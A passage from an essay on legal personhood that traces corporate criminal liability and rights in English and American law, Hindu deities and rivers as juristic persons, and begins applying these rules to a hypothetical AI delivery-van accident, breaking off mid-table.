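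Dewey thought theories of legal personality had sometimes got in the way of deciding what rights and duties a party should have, and that American companies had benefited when judges mixed the theories up. A company could hold property as a single entity and then cite its fictitious nature to escape obligations that a human being would have had to meet.

Dewey proposed asking what changes when something has rights and duties. Making a tree a legal person with duties does not change how it grows, but people and companies behave differently when they can be sued. Applying his approach to an AI agent would mean finding out whether a debt in the agent's name would change what the agent does, or what the people behind it do.

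Chesterman doubts that the company is a good legal model for AI. A company's decisions can ultimately be traced to the people who run and own it, whereas even an AI system's makers may not be able to explain what it did.

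## How corporations came to have fault and rights

Chesterman traces a company's decisions to the people who run it, and judges eventually used the same idea to convict companies of crimes. Earlier lawyers thought this impossible. Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, supposedly said that nobody could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Blackstone wrote that a corporation could not commit treason or felony, though its members could.

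Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to deceive, and a company has no mind. It can't be imprisoned either, and if a court fines it, the loss falls on shareholders who may have known nothing about the crime. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considered this objection in 1973 and again in its 2022 options paper, *Corporate Criminal Liability*. Its reply is that shareholders take the profits and accept the risk of bad management, including criminal management. That is a fair answer for shareholders but a poorer one for the company's unpaid suppliers, who never shared in the profits and may lose money if the fine bankrupts it.

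### Railways under indictment

English courts began with cases in which a company had failed to perform a duty that only it owed. In 1842 the Court of Queen's Bench allowed an indictment, a formal criminal charge, against the Birmingham and Gloucester Railway for ignoring an order to build arches connecting land that its line had cut in two. The failure to perform the duty was enough, without proof of a guilty mind. The greater difficulty was that a defendant at an ordinary criminal trial had to appear in person, which a company could not do. The solution was to move such cases to the Queen's Bench, where a lawyer could appear for the company.

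The Great North of England Railway then argued that a company could be guilty of failing to act but not of doing something wrong. It had cut through a public road and built a bridge that broke the conditions in its Act of Parliament. Lord Denman, the chief justice, rejected the distinction in 1846, a few months before Parliament abolished deodands. He pointed out that a company that builds a bridge without the required parapets could be said either to have built a bad bridge or to have failed to build a good one. He agreed that prosecutors could charge the individuals involved, but said that the public would not know who had voted for the work, and that the labourers who did it could never afford to put it right. He still thought that a company could not commit crimes such as treason or perjury, which depend on a corrupt mind.

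### A rebate on sugar

American courts considered whether a corporation can have a guilty mind in a case about freight charges. Federal law required railways to charge every customer the published rate. For most of 1904 the rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds, but two traffic managers of the New York Central agreed that a Detroit dealer should pay 18 cents, so that he would not ship by water. The railway collected the full rate and later refunded the difference. The sugar companies' agent marked one of his letters "private and confidential", and a book recording the refund claims disappeared. A jury convicted the railway and its assistant traffic manager. The court fined the railway $108,000 and the manager $6,000.

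The railway appealed, and its lawyers argued before the U.S. Supreme Court in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909) that the fine took property from innocent shareholders without giving them a hearing. They also argued that neither the directors nor the shareholders could lawfully authorise a crime, so the managers' crime could not be the company's.

Justice Day disagreed. Under vicarious liability, employers already had to pay damages for wrongs their employees committed at work, even against orders. Day said he was going "only a step farther" by attributing the managers' knowledge and intent to the railway in order to punish it. He accepted that a company cannot commit some crimes, but saw no reason to include rebating among them. He also argued that the ban on rebates had failed while only individuals faced punishment, because the companies kept the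 business that the rebates brought in.

Going from damages to a conviction was a bigger step than Day made it sound. Damages move a loss from the victim to someone who can better bear it, and a court can order them without blaming the employer, but a conviction is a statement of blame. The enforcement argument holds without the comparison to damages, though, and federal courts have since applied the rule well beyond railway rates. Under that rule, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and intends, at least in part, to benefit the company.

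### The directing mind

English judges looked for a guilty person senior enough to count as the company itself. The idea came from a shipping case, *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915). The *Edward Dawson*, a tanker with defective boilers, ran aground, and her cargo of benzine burned. A statute excused a shipowner from paying for a fire that happened without his "actual fault or privity", much like the American rule that the *Dali*'s owner relied on. The owner here was a company, so the court had to decide whose fault counted as the company's. Viscount Haldane said that a court must find the person who was "the directing mind and will of the corporation". That was John Lennard, who managed the ship, and the company had not shown that he was free of fault.

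In 1944 courts began to convict companies of crimes that require intent by treating a manager's wrong as the company's own, rather than holding the company vicariously liable for it. This makes the blame easier to justify, but fewer people's crimes count against the company.

The restriction determined the outcome of *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* in the House of Lords. A Tesco shop had advertised cut-price washing powder when only full-price packs were on the shelf, and the store manager had failed to check the display. The Trade Descriptions Act excused a defendant who had taken proper care if the fault was "another person's". The magistrates found that Tesco had taken care but thought its manager could not be "another person". The Lords held that he was, and Lord Reid explained that the directors and other top managers "speak and act as the company", whereas their subordinates carry out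 orders, even if they have some discretion.

Tesco deserved to win on the magistrates' findings, since it had a sensible system and one man had not followed it. But the Lords' test also applied to companies that were less careful. Directors of a large business are less involved in its daily work than directors of a small one, so they are less likely to commit its crimes in person. The judges also disagreed about how to identify the directing mind. Lord Diplock looked at who held power under the company's constitution, while Viscount Dilhorne looked for whoever was in actual control and answered to nobody else in the company.

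Lord Hoffmann suggested a more flexible method in *Meridian v Securities Commission* (1995), a New Zealand appeal to the Privy Council in London. Meridian's chief investment officer had used its money to buy a large stake in another company without telling the directors. The law required investors to disclose such a stake as soon as they knew they had it. Hoffmann asked whose knowledge the rule was meant to cover. If only the directors' knowledge counted, a company could avoid disclosure by not telling its directors, so he held that the officer's knowledge was enough. English judges had used similar reasoning in a 1993 case about a cashier at another Tesco who sold a video to an underage child. The defence depended on whether the seller knew the customer's age, and the court counted the cashier's knowledge because Tesco's directors would never meet the customer.

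That method works best for narrow offences. Fraud covers anything from a forged cheque to a misleading prospectus, so judges inferring a special rule for it could reach different answers in every case. In 2018 Mr Justice Jay refused to create one when the Serious Fraud Office prosecuted Barclays over its fundraising from Qatar during the 2008 financial crisis. He applied the ordinary test and held that even a chief executive's dishonesty does not count as the bank's unless the executive had full authority over the particular deal, so the charges failed.

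Companies were still often prosecuted. Prosecutors had much less difficulty with offences that require no guilty mind, and the Law Commission counted more than 5,000 convictions of corporations and other bodies in 2020.

### The senior manager rule

In December 2023, Parliament changed the test for economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, so that a company committed the offence if a senior manager did so while acting within her actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced this with a similar rule for every criminal offence, and applies to conduct since 29 June 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a senior manager is someone with a significant role in running, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Her job title is not decisive, and a regional manager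 or head of human resources might qualify.

The law firm says that section 250 is harsher than American law in that the manager need not have meant to benefit the company. If a finance director pays the company's money into her own account, prosecutors could in theory charge the company with defrauding itself. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) gives the same interpretation and notes that good compliance procedures are no defence. However, the manager must have acted within her authority. Mondaq explains that she must have been doing the type of thing her job generally allowed, such as making payments in the case of a finance director, though nobody need have authorised the crime.

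The practical effect of these rules depends on prosecutors, who should charge a company only if doing so is in the public interest. Prosecuting a company for a crime in which it was the victim would rarely meet that test. By late May 2026, prosecutors had not brought any cases under the 2023 rule. They often prefer a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the case while the company pays a penalty and reforms itself. In 2021, the engineering firm Amec Foster Wheeler Energy agreed to pay more than £46 million in penalties and give up about the same amount in profits over alleged bribery. These agreements are available mainly for economic crimes, so for most of the offences that section 250 has added, prosecutors must either prosecute the company or drop the case.

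### One false invoice, three rules

Suppose Dev, a junior sales representative at a lift-maintenance company with 3,000 staff, bills a hospital £40,000 for inspections that never took place. He does it to meet his sales target, and the hospital pays the company, not him. Company policy forbids false invoices, and none of his managers knows about this one. Dev is guilty of fraud everywhere, and the hospital can recover its money from the company. Legal rules differ on whether the company is guilty too.

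Under the American rule, the company is guilty. Sending invoices is part of Dev's job, and he meant the company to have the money. The policy does not protect the company. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld Hilton's antitrust conviction even though a hotel purchasing agent had disobeyed his instructions. The company is not guilty under the directing mind test, because Dev ranks far below the board, or under the senior manager rule, because he is not a manager.

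The company could still face a separate British charge of failing to prevent fraud. This offence covers fraud that junior employees of large organisations commit to benefit the business. The company would be convicted of failing to prevent the fraud, not of committing it. The Law Commission rejected the American rule as a general one for Britain, but the prevention offence achieves much of the same result, except that a company can avoid conviction by proving that it had reasonable procedures.

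If the head of the northern region, who runs a third of the business, told Dev to send the invoice, the result under the American rule is the same. Under the directing mind test the company is probably still not guilty, because she answers to the chief executive. Under the senior manager rule it is guilty of fraud. If the chief executive had given the order, the company would probably be guilty under all three rules, although after the Barclays case its lawyers would check whether the board had kept control of hospital contracts.

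None of these rules works well if nobody is dishonest. One employee might know that the inspections did not happen, another might send the invoice, and the hospital might have told a third that it relies on the reports. In 1987 an American appeals court let a jury combine what a bank's employees knew about a customer who was splitting up cash withdrawals that the bank had a duty to report. The Fraud Lawyers Association urged the Law Commission to adopt something similar. Combining employees' knowledge is reasonable for a duty to report facts, but it is harder to establish an intention to deceive by combining what three honest people knew.

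Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, told the Commission that a company's systems could show its intentions, much as following a map shows where a person means to go. On this view, if the lift company's software billed for every scheduled inspection and the directors left it running after complaints, the company's intention could be shown without finding a dishonest clerk. The Commission rejected corporate culture and similar models as a general rule, preferring tests that depend on identifying a person. Those tests would be hard to apply to a business that an AI agent runs without managers, which is why a Delaware draft bill would presume that the agent intends its acts.

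### A college charter and a railway's fences

While these rules on guilt were developing, American companies were winning constitutional rights under a doctrine that Kurki calls idiosyncratic. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature took over Dartmouth College, a private college with a royal charter from 1769, by enlarging its board of trustees and giving the state a say in appointments. The old trustees sued. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbade the state from altering it without the trustees' consent.

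The decision protected corporations from legislatures only as far as their charters did. Justice Story pointed out that a state could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it, and many states then did so.

*Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) has a larger reputation than it deserves. California let ordinary landowners, but not railroads, deduct their mortgages when calculating property tax. The Southern Pacific refused to pay and invoked the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, which forbids a state to deny any "person" the equal protection of the laws. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Waite told them that the justices did not want to hear argument on whether the amendment's protection covered corporations, because "we are all of opinion that it does".

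The written opinion did not decide the point. The railway won because the state's assessors had wrongly included the fences along the track in its valuation, and nobody could separate the tax on the fences from the rest. Waite's remark survives because the court reporter put it in his summary at the head of the case, though such summaries have no legal force. Within three years the justices were treating the point as settled. In 1897 they used the amendment to strike down a Texas law that made railways, but not other defendants, pay the lawyers' fees of people who won small claims.

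### Films, faith and company records

*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) concerned a non-profit corporation that wanted to offer a film hostile to Hillary Clinton on cable television during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts shortly before an election. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, five to four. Justice Kennedy relied on the public's interest in hearing political speech and on the right of citizens to speak through associations, rather than on any likeness between corporations and human speakers. Justice Stevens replied in dissent that corporations have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires". His point matters less than it seems if speech is valuable for what it gives listeners, but it has more force when the right concerns conscience.

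In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered whether a company could have a right to exercise religion. The Green family owned a chain of craft shops with about 13,000 employees and objected on religious grounds to four kinds of contraception that federal rules required its health insurance to cover. Refusing could have cost about $475 million a year. The Greens relied on a statute protecting a "person's" exercise of religion, not on the Constitution. Justice Alito, writing for a majority of five, reasoned that Congress protects companies in order to protect the people behind them, so a family company could hold the right.

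But company law separates owners from the company for other purposes. A supplier with an unpaid bill cannot collect it from the Greens, just as the creditors of Aron Salomon's company could not collect from him in 1897. Alito's opinion attributes the owners' beliefs to the company, even though the owners are not liable for its debts. This is not contradictory, since Congress can connect the two for one purpose and separate them for another, but it means that the word "person" cannot explain the result.

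In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Court held that a corporation cannot use the privilege against self-incrimination, one of the main rights of a criminal defendant, to keep its records from a grand jury. It reasoned that the state creates corporations and keeps the right to inspect how they use their powers. The same decision gave corporations some protection against unreasonable searches. In 1988 the Court went further and held that even a man who owned and ran his company alone had to hand over its records, though they might incriminate him.

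### Whether liability led to rights

The dates suggest that corporate fault and corporate rights developed separately. Dartmouth won its case 27 years before Lord Denman's ruling, and Waite made his remark 23 years before the New York Central's conviction reached the Supreme Court. American state courts had convicted companies in between, but the rights cases were about charters and taxes, and the justices did not present the rights as a reward for bearing duties. The refusal to give companies the privilege against self-incrimination also suggests this. If guilt brought rights with it, this privilege ought to have come first, yet American companies have faced prosecution without it for well over a century.

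The best evidence that liability led to rights comes from a 1939 English libel case, *Triplex Safety Glass v Lancegaye*, in which the Court of Appeal allowed a company to claim the privilege against self-incrimination. Lord Justice du Parcq reasoned that because a company could now be convicted and punished, it should have the safeguards that English law gives "even to the least deserving of natural persons". Similarly, in 2012 the US Supreme Court overturned an $18 million penalty against a gas company that had stored mercury illegally. The Court held that a jury, not the judge, had to decide how many days the offence had lasted, since the maximum fine depended on it.

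Criminal liability has brought companies some rights, mostly those that protect a defendant at trial. It does not explain why companies have free speech rights or religious exemptions. In the cases about those rights, companies were resisting a burden, as the Southern Pacific resisted a tax. The New York Central also resisted a burden in 1909. Its lawyers argued that the presumption of innocence and equal protection applied to a corporation as fully as to an individual, while also arguing that a corporation could not commit the crime it was charged with.

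Judges have also derived a company's guilt from its employees or managers, but its rights mostly from its owners or members. The New York Central's shareholders paid for what two traffic managers intended, and Hobby Lobby's religion was that of its owners, the Greens, whatever its 13,000 employees believed. This fits the view of Alexander and colleagues that a corporate person is a device for arranging relations among people who already exist.

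American ships show that liability does little to bring an entity rights unless someone has a reason to seek them. Ships could commit wrongs but could not sue. Shipowners had no reason to seek rights for their ships because they could go to court themselves. Shareholders did have a reason to seek rights for the corporation, because the property at stake belonged to it.

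## How Hindu deities own property and sue through human managers

Indian judges have held that land given for the worship of a Hindu god belongs to the deity, which can sue for it through a human being. The donor gives up his own claim to the land, and the priest who looks after it is supposed to be the god's servant. If the priest starts to treat the land as his own, a court needs to know whose it is. Worshippers at a temple therefore have more reason than shipowners to want a nonhuman party to have rights.

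### From the gift to the lawsuit

Between 1914 and 1916 Sheo Ghulam, a childless Hindu in the north Indian village of Bhadesia, built a temple and had priests install an idol of Radhakrishna in it. In 1919 he made a will leaving all his lands to the god, according to the Indian Supreme Court's judgment in *Deoki Nandan v. Murlidhar* (Venkatarama Ayyar, 1956). He managed the temple himself until he died in 1928.

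Under Hindu law, a donor can make a deity the owner of property without creating a trust, by giving up his rights over it and dedicating it to a religious purpose. Under English law, Sheo Ghulam would have needed trustees to own the land and use it for the temple. The deity's human manager, the shebait, has possession of the land, collects the rent, pays for the flowers, food and priests, and brings lawsuits to protect the property. The founder usually acts as the first shebait, and the office passes to his heirs unless he arranges something else.

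Suppose a deity owns three shops. If a storm destroys the temple roof, the deity's manager, called a shebait, may sell one shop to pay for repairs, and the buyer will own it. If he sells the shop to pay his gambling debts, the deity can get it back, because a sale binds the deity only if the temple needed it or the deity benefited.

Judges often compare the deity to a child who has inherited property, with the shebait (manager) as guardian. But the deity never comes of age, so it cannot later demand accounts from the shebait, as a child could.

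The law does not treat the deity as a child for every purpose. In 1904 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for India, heard the case of a shebait who was a minor when his right to sue over temple land arose. He sued within three years of coming of age. The council held that he was in time because the right to sue belonged to him and not to the idol, so the manager's own minority extended the deadline.

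According to the Supreme Court of India (2019), in its judgment on the disputed holy site at Ayodhya, the juristic person that owns the property is the donor's religious purpose, which the idol represents. The owner is neither the statue itself nor God. Many Hindus regard all their deities as forms of one Supreme Being, and if that being owned every temple's land, two temples in a boundary dispute would be the same party.

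A Bengali who died in 1890 left property for the worship of an image of the goddess Kali, but nobody consecrated the image until 1894. The Calcutta High Court upheld the gift because the recipient was the purpose, which already existed. In another Bengali case, a river washed away a temple and its idol of Shiva. The Maharaja whose family had given the land set up a new image, but the shebaits refused to serve it, arguing that their duty had ended when the old one was lost. The court held that the endowment had survived and that the shebaits, who held the land in return for performing the worship, still had to perform it.

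### Offerings at Dakor

Judges in British India worked out much of this doctrine in disputes over temple money. By the 1880s, pilgrims to the temple at Dakor, in western India, were giving far more than the worship cost. The temple's servants, who received the gifts, claimed them as their own property. Several people with an interest in the temple asked the Bombay High Court to appoint someone to take charge of the offerings and account for them.

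The servants' lawyer admitted that they could not sell the god's lands. Justice West thought this admission defeated their claim to the cash and jewels, because a god that could own land could own those too. Whoever took possession of them had to use them for the temple. West wrote that the servants presented the idol as a god when they invited gifts, but treated it as "a mere block of stone" when they wanted to keep the gifts. He held that Hindu law, like Roman law, recognised foundations, which are funds that belong to a charitable or religious purpose rather than to any human owner.

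In 1904 Justice Ayyangar of the Madras High Court suggested that the community of worshippers, rather than the idol, might equally well be the juristic person that owns temple property, and he thought the choice made no practical difference. Judges settled on the idol partly because worshippers already spoke of it as a person, much as sailors did of ships.

Scholars disagree about whether the doctrine is really Hindu. B. K. Mukherjea, a Chief Justice of India who wrote a standard treatise on religious endowments, treated it as part of Hindu law, and noted that Indian rulers had acted against the abuse of temple property long before the British did. Gautam Patel, in a 2010 article that the Supreme Court of India quoted, traced it to colonial land administration. Officials wanted to know who owned each piece of land so that they could tax or exempt it. They found large estates in the hands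 of managers who plainly did not own them, so they treated the idol, the most permanent thing about a temple, as the owner. *Courting the Divine* (2024), a conference paper, argues that the British hastily applied Western theories of legal personhood to an image that fits none of them, and that Indian law can no longer justify the result.

Sources differ on whether gods can own property. Medieval inscriptions in south India record gifts of land to Shiva, and some name a lesser saint as the god's steward in temple business. But opponents of the Kali bequest relied on an old rule of Hindu law that allowed gifts only to sentient beings. Shabara, an ancient commentator on ritual, thought that "the god's field" was only a figure of speech, since gods do not use fields as owners do.

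Patel's explanation fits the land registers better than it fits Dakor, where the dispute was over jewels and cash and did not involve the tax collector. The most likely explanation is a mixture. Donors and kings had spoken of gods as owners for centuries, and colonial judges turned this language into a party that could appear in court, with a manager who answered to the court.

### The Mullick family's idol

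In *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (Shaw, 1925), the Privy Council considered what happens when the people who speak for a deity disagree. Mutty Lal Mullick, a rich man in Calcutta, had set up a family idol in his house before he died in 1846. His adopted son Jadulal later built a worship hall between two family houses and dedicated it to the idol in an 1888 deed. The deed barred anyone from removing the idol unless the family provided another hall worth at least as much.

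After Jadulal died, his heirs divided the estate and agreed to take year-long turns conducting the idol's worship. Two branches of the family got the houses next to the hall. Pramatha, the second son, got money instead and built a house elsewhere. He took the idol home for his turns in 1911 and 1914 and brought it back each time. When his turn came again in 1917, his relative Pradyumna, who had recently come of age, objected that the 1888 deed forbade the move.

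One lawyer in the lower court argued that the idols had been Jadulal's personal property, and accepted under questioning that Jadulal could have thrown them into the river. Lord Shaw rejected this, holding that the idol was a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued, and that no custodian had the right to destroy it. The deed could not tie the idol to the building, because it had given the building to the idol without giving the idol to anyone. Shaw concluded that "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected".

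Shaw meant that the shebait, the idol's manager, decides where it should live, as long as the worship stays reverent and the rest of the family can still take part. This favoured Pramatha, whose turn it was. The idol's "will" was mainly a reason why a dead man's deed could not bind the current shebait.

Shaw also noticed that the outcome might seriously affect the idol, but only the quarrelling shebaits represented it, and each was arguing for himself. The women of the family, who had a right to worship but could not be managers, were not in court. He therefore sent the case back to Calcutta so that the women could join it and the court could appoint the idol a disinterested next friend, a person who sues or defends for a party that cannot act for itself. The judges there would then draw up a scheme for the worship.

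### A worshipper sues for a house

In *Bishwanath And Anr vs Shri Thakur Radhaballabhji & Ors* (Subba Rao 1967), the manager of a temple in Kanpur had sold the deity's house in 1942 for 10,000 rupees and made no attempt to get it back. Yasodanandan, a worshipper who had helped him run the temple, sued in 1946 as the deity's next friend. The buyer replied that the house had belonged to the manager personally, that it was falling down, and that only the manager could sue for the deity.

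The lower courts found that the price was too low and that the sale had not benefited the deity. On appeal, the Supreme Court had to decide whether Yasodanandan could bring the case. Chief Justice Subba Rao accepted that normally only the shebait can represent an idol. But a shebait who has sold the deity's house will rarely sue to undo his own sale. Worshippers could have him removed and then wait for his successor to sue, but by then the property might be beyond recovery. Subba Rao compared the idol to a minor whose guardian has abandoned her, and held that a worshipper could sue on its behalf.

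Worshippers who sue over the running of a public religious trust need official permission under India's Code of Civil Procedure. According to the official Supreme Court Reports, the Advocate-General, the state's senior lawyer, had refused it in the dispute over Sheo Ghulam's temple. Subba Rao held that Yasodanandan did not need permission, because the deity was a separate legal person enforcing its own right to its house.

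The buyer had to hand over the house and pay 1,400 rupees for his past use of it, plus 45 rupees for each further month. The deity had to return his 10,000 rupees within two months of the trial court's decree, which might have been hard for a small temple whose manager had spent the money. The remedy also depended on a devotee with the patience to litigate, and the Supreme Court did not give its judgment until 25 years after the sale.

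### Taxes, land and shares

A Hindu deity can be taxed on the income from its property. In *Yogendra Nath Naskar* (1969), India's Supreme Court held that a deity was an "individual" under the Income Tax Act of 1922. Justice Ramaswami saw no reason why a deity that could own land, collect rent and go to court should escape tax on the income. The shebaits pay the tax out of the deity's funds.

Separate legal personhood can also let deities keep more land. Bihar, like other Indian states, limited how much farmland one owner could keep. A donor there had given land to two deities in separate temples, and officials disagreed about whether the deities should get one allowance or two. In 1999 the Supreme Court treated them as distinct legal persons, each with its own allowance. The High Court had doubted that the second deity existed because it could not find such an image in Hindu scripture, but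 the Supreme Court looked to what the worshippers believed. William Carlton had divided his New York taxis among ten companies for a similar advantage, although the donor in Bihar may well have had only religious motives.

Madhya Pradesh ordered its officials to delete priests' names from the records of temple land because priests were selling the land. The priests objected, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the ownership column should name only the deity, since a priest manages the land and does not own it. The rule would have helped in Kanpur, where the buyer claimed that he was dealing with the house's real owner. Anybody who checks the register can now see that the man offering to sell is not the owner.

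The government sometimes occupies temple land. A public office in the Erode district of Tamil Nadu stands on just over an acre that belongs to a temple. According to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court says temple property cannot be taken over by government* (2026), the Supreme Court raised the monthly rent from 13,235 to 31,000 rupees in October 2026 and ruled out a government takeover of temple property even for public purposes.

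Courts do not let deities do everything that other owners can. In 2010 a religious trust at Sangli, in Maharashtra, wanted to open share-trading accounts in the names of five deities, which already had tax numbers and bank accounts. The company that keeps the electronic share records refused, and the Bombay High Court upheld the refusal. The judges thought that trading shares takes skill and expertise that nobody should expect of a deity. This is a poor reason, because human managers already collect rent for deities, and an infant can own shares through a guardian. A better reason would have been that a shebait could lose the value of a temple's field on the stock market in an afternoon, whereas to sell the field he has to find a buyer and sign a deed, and worshippers may notice.

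### The celibate god of Sabarimala

The deities in these cases had the kind of rights an owner needs. Devotees of Ayyappa, the god of the Sabarimala temple in Kerala, sought further rights for him. They worship him there as a celibate, and by custom the temple did not admit women aged between 10 and 50. In September 2018 the Supreme Court lifted the ban by four votes to one (Mohanty 2026, *Sabarimala case*).

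A lawyer for some devotees had argued that Ayyappa, as a legal person, had constitutional rights that protected his vow, including rights to privacy and to practise his religion. Justice Chandrachud, one of the majority, rejected the argument. He reasoned that statutes and earlier decisions had given deities limited rights for particular purposes, mostly concerning property, and that this did not imply that they had the constitutional rights of human beings.

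In *Hobby Lobby* (2014), the American Supreme Court allowed a company's religious claim by attributing its owners' beliefs to it. That would be harder at Sabarimala. The Green family, who owned the company, agreed about contraception, but the worshippers of Ayyappa, Sabarimala's deity, include women who want to enter the temple. A judge who enforced the god's wishes would have to decide which worshippers had understood them, and in practice the people running the temple would speak for the god.

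Other devotees asked the court to review its decision. In 2019, without confirming or reversing the 2018 ruling, it sent a larger bench seven wider questions about religious freedom, including how that freedom relates to the right to equality. Nine judges heard 16 days of argument, ending on 14 May 2026. Justice Nagarathna, one of the nine, has hinted that they will rule before the court's holiday begins on 18 December, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December*. They could answer all seven questions without deciding whether a god has constitutional rights.

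### Ram Lalla and the land at Ayodhya

The most important modern case about a deity's personhood concerned a plot of land in the north Indian town of Ayodhya. Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born there, on the spot where a mosque, the Babri Masjid, had stood since the sixteenth century. One night in December 1949, a group of Hindus put idols of Ram inside the mosque, and Muslims could no longer pray there. Hindu worshippers, an order of monks and the Sunni Central Waqf Board, which looks after Muslim religious property, went to court.

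In 1989 a retired High Court judge, Deoki Nandan Agarwal, filed another suit as next friend of two new plaintiffs, Ram Lalla (the infant Ram, whose idols were at the site) and the birthplace itself. In 1992 a crowd demolished the mosque. In 2010 the Allahabad High Court divided the land equally among Ram Lalla, the monks and the Waqf Board, and all sides appealed.

Nobody, not even the Waqf Board's lawyer, Rajeev Dhavan, disputed that Ram Lalla was a legal person, but the Supreme Court of India still explained why. No founder had signed a deed giving property to this idol, but Hindus had worshipped Ram at the site for a very long time, and the law needed a party through which to protect their worship and settle who should manage it.

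The claim made on behalf of the birthplace was the more ambitious one. Ram Lalla's lawyers argued that worshippers regarded the ground itself as divine, so the land was a person and not property. If so, nobody else could own or possess any of it. A court could not divide it, which would undo the 2010 judgment, and Muslims would have no claim based on the centuries the mosque had stood there. The judges were sceptical from the start. The Pioneer's *How birthplace of deity can be juristic person, asks SC* (2019) reported that in August 2019 they asked counsel how a birthplace could be a juristic person.

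In November 2019 all five judges rejected the claim that Ram's birthplace was itself a legal person. They reasoned that courts had made idols legal persons because, when a donor gave away land, it was otherwise unclear in law who had received it. Nobody had given the birthplace to anyone, so that problem did not arise. The new legal person would also have had no clear boundaries. A deed of gift describes the land it covers, but believers might disagree about whether the birthplace was a room, a house or the whole town. Counsel suggested that the path worshippers walked around the site marked the boundary, but the judges replied that people walk around a shrine as an act of worship, not to mark its limits.

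The Ayodhya judges' main objection was that if faith alone could turn land into a legal person, one community's belief would extinguish every other claim to it. The Privy Council had refused something similar in 1933, when two branches of the Jain religion disputed a sacred hill of 25 square miles. It accepted that both believed the hill was holy, but held that this did not settle who owned it. The Ayodhya judges said, in words quoted by the journalist Prakash, that courts could not reduce ownership to a question of "which community's faith is stronger".

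Ram Lalla's senior lawyer, K. Parasaran, then argued that the land was a self-manifested deity. Hindus recognise some deities, such as a rock or a block of ice in the shape of a god, as self-manifested, and these need no donor or consecration. He cited the temple at Chidambaram, where worshippers pray to an empty space behind a curtain. The judges accepted that a natural object might become a juristic person in this way, but only if something physical distinguished it. Otherwise people could make the same claim for the site of a god's wedding or ascent to heaven. Apart from the worshippers' belief, nothing distinguished this ground from any other.

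Ram Lalla still won. The judges decided on the balance of probabilities that the Hindu evidence of possession was stronger. They awarded the whole plot to the deity, as Supreme Court Observer's *Ayodhya Title Dispute* records, and ordered the government to give the Waqf Board five acres elsewhere. They held that the order of monks had not proved it was the shebait, so the next friend had been entitled to sue. They also held that time limits apply to a deity's lawsuits, even if judges compare the deity to a child.

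The outcome is uncomfortable because the judges said that placing the idols in 1949 and destroying the mosque were both unlawful. The court's refusal to treat the land as a person made no difference to what the deity got in this case, but it means that Hindus who claim the site of another mosque cannot win just by showing that they believe the ground is sacred.

### A bronze Shiva in London

Indian courts developed these rules for India, but in 1991 the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether a Hindu temple could sue in London. In 1976 a labourer at Pathur, in Tamil Nadu, dug up a bronze of Shiva as lord of the dance and sold it. In 1982 the Bumper Development Corporation, a Canadian company, bought it in good faith from a London dealer who had supplied a false history for it. The police seized the bronze, and Bumper sued to get it back. The rival claimants were India, Tamil Nadu, the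 ruined temple, and a stone emblem of Shiva that people had found at the site and put back in the temple.

Bumper argued that a temple was little more than a heap of stones and could not sue in English law. The court accepted that a temple could not have sued under English rules alone. But English judges regularly let foreign companies sue because they are legal persons at home, and the court saw no harm in treating a Hindu temple the same way. It allowed the temple to claim the bronze through the person entitled to represent it under Indian law. The temple won, and the bronze went back to India.

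The court did not have to decide whether the stone emblem could also sue, since the temple's claim was enough. Nor did it create any juristic persons under English law, so an English village could not have relied on the case to make its own standing stones a claimant. But the decision does mean that when one country recognises an unusual legal person, courts in other countries may let it sue.

### Two rivers

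In March 2017 New Zealand's parliament passed the Te Awa Tupua Act, which gave the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, the rights, duties and liabilities of a legal person. The Māori of the river regard it as an ancestor and had protested about its treatment since the 1870s. The Act came out of a negotiated settlement of their claims.

Two guardians act in the river's name, one nominated by the Māori groups with interests in the river and the other by the government. The Act requires them to take responsibility for the river's liabilities on its behalf. It transferred the government's share of the riverbed to the river itself, and the settlement set up a fund of 30 million New Zealand dollars for the river's health. The Act did not give the river ownership of the water or change private property rights. A shebait looks after a deity's land in a similar way, but for the river the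 legislature decided in advance who would speak for it, what it owned and how much money it would start with.

In the same month, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and their tributaries to be legal persons. The judges wanted to protect the rivers from pollution, and relied on the decisions about Hindu idols, including the 1969 tax case. They named three officials as the rivers' guardians, among them the state's chief secretary, its most senior civil servant.

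A deity usually becomes a legal person when a donor gives it property, but the High Court made the rivers legal persons without giving them any. The state government appealed to the Supreme Court, pointing out that the Ganges also flows through other states, where Uttarakhand's officials have no authority. The government also asked who would pay if the river flooded and people drowned, and whether their families could sue the chief secretary or the state for damages. In July 2017 the Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

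## One AI accident worked through each of the older rules

Uttarakhand's government asked who would pay if a river that counted as a legal person drowned somebody. The answer differs greatly under the older rules, and applying each of them to the same invented accident shows the differences in dollars.

Suppose a grocery firm puts an AI agent in charge of a delivery van. The firm is the agent's operator, the person or company that puts an agent to work. The van is worth $80,000, and the agent pays for electricity, tyres and repairs from an account that holds $120,000. One evening the van runs a red light and kills a cyclist. The van is barely scratched, and her family's damages come to $5 million.

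### Who pays under each rule

Suppose also that judges are willing to apply rules made for ships and temples to a van.

| Rule | Named in the case | Who loses, and how much | What the family gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deodand | The van | The van's owner, up to $80,000 | Nothing |
| Action in rem | The van | The van's owner, $80,000 | $80,000 (1.6%) |
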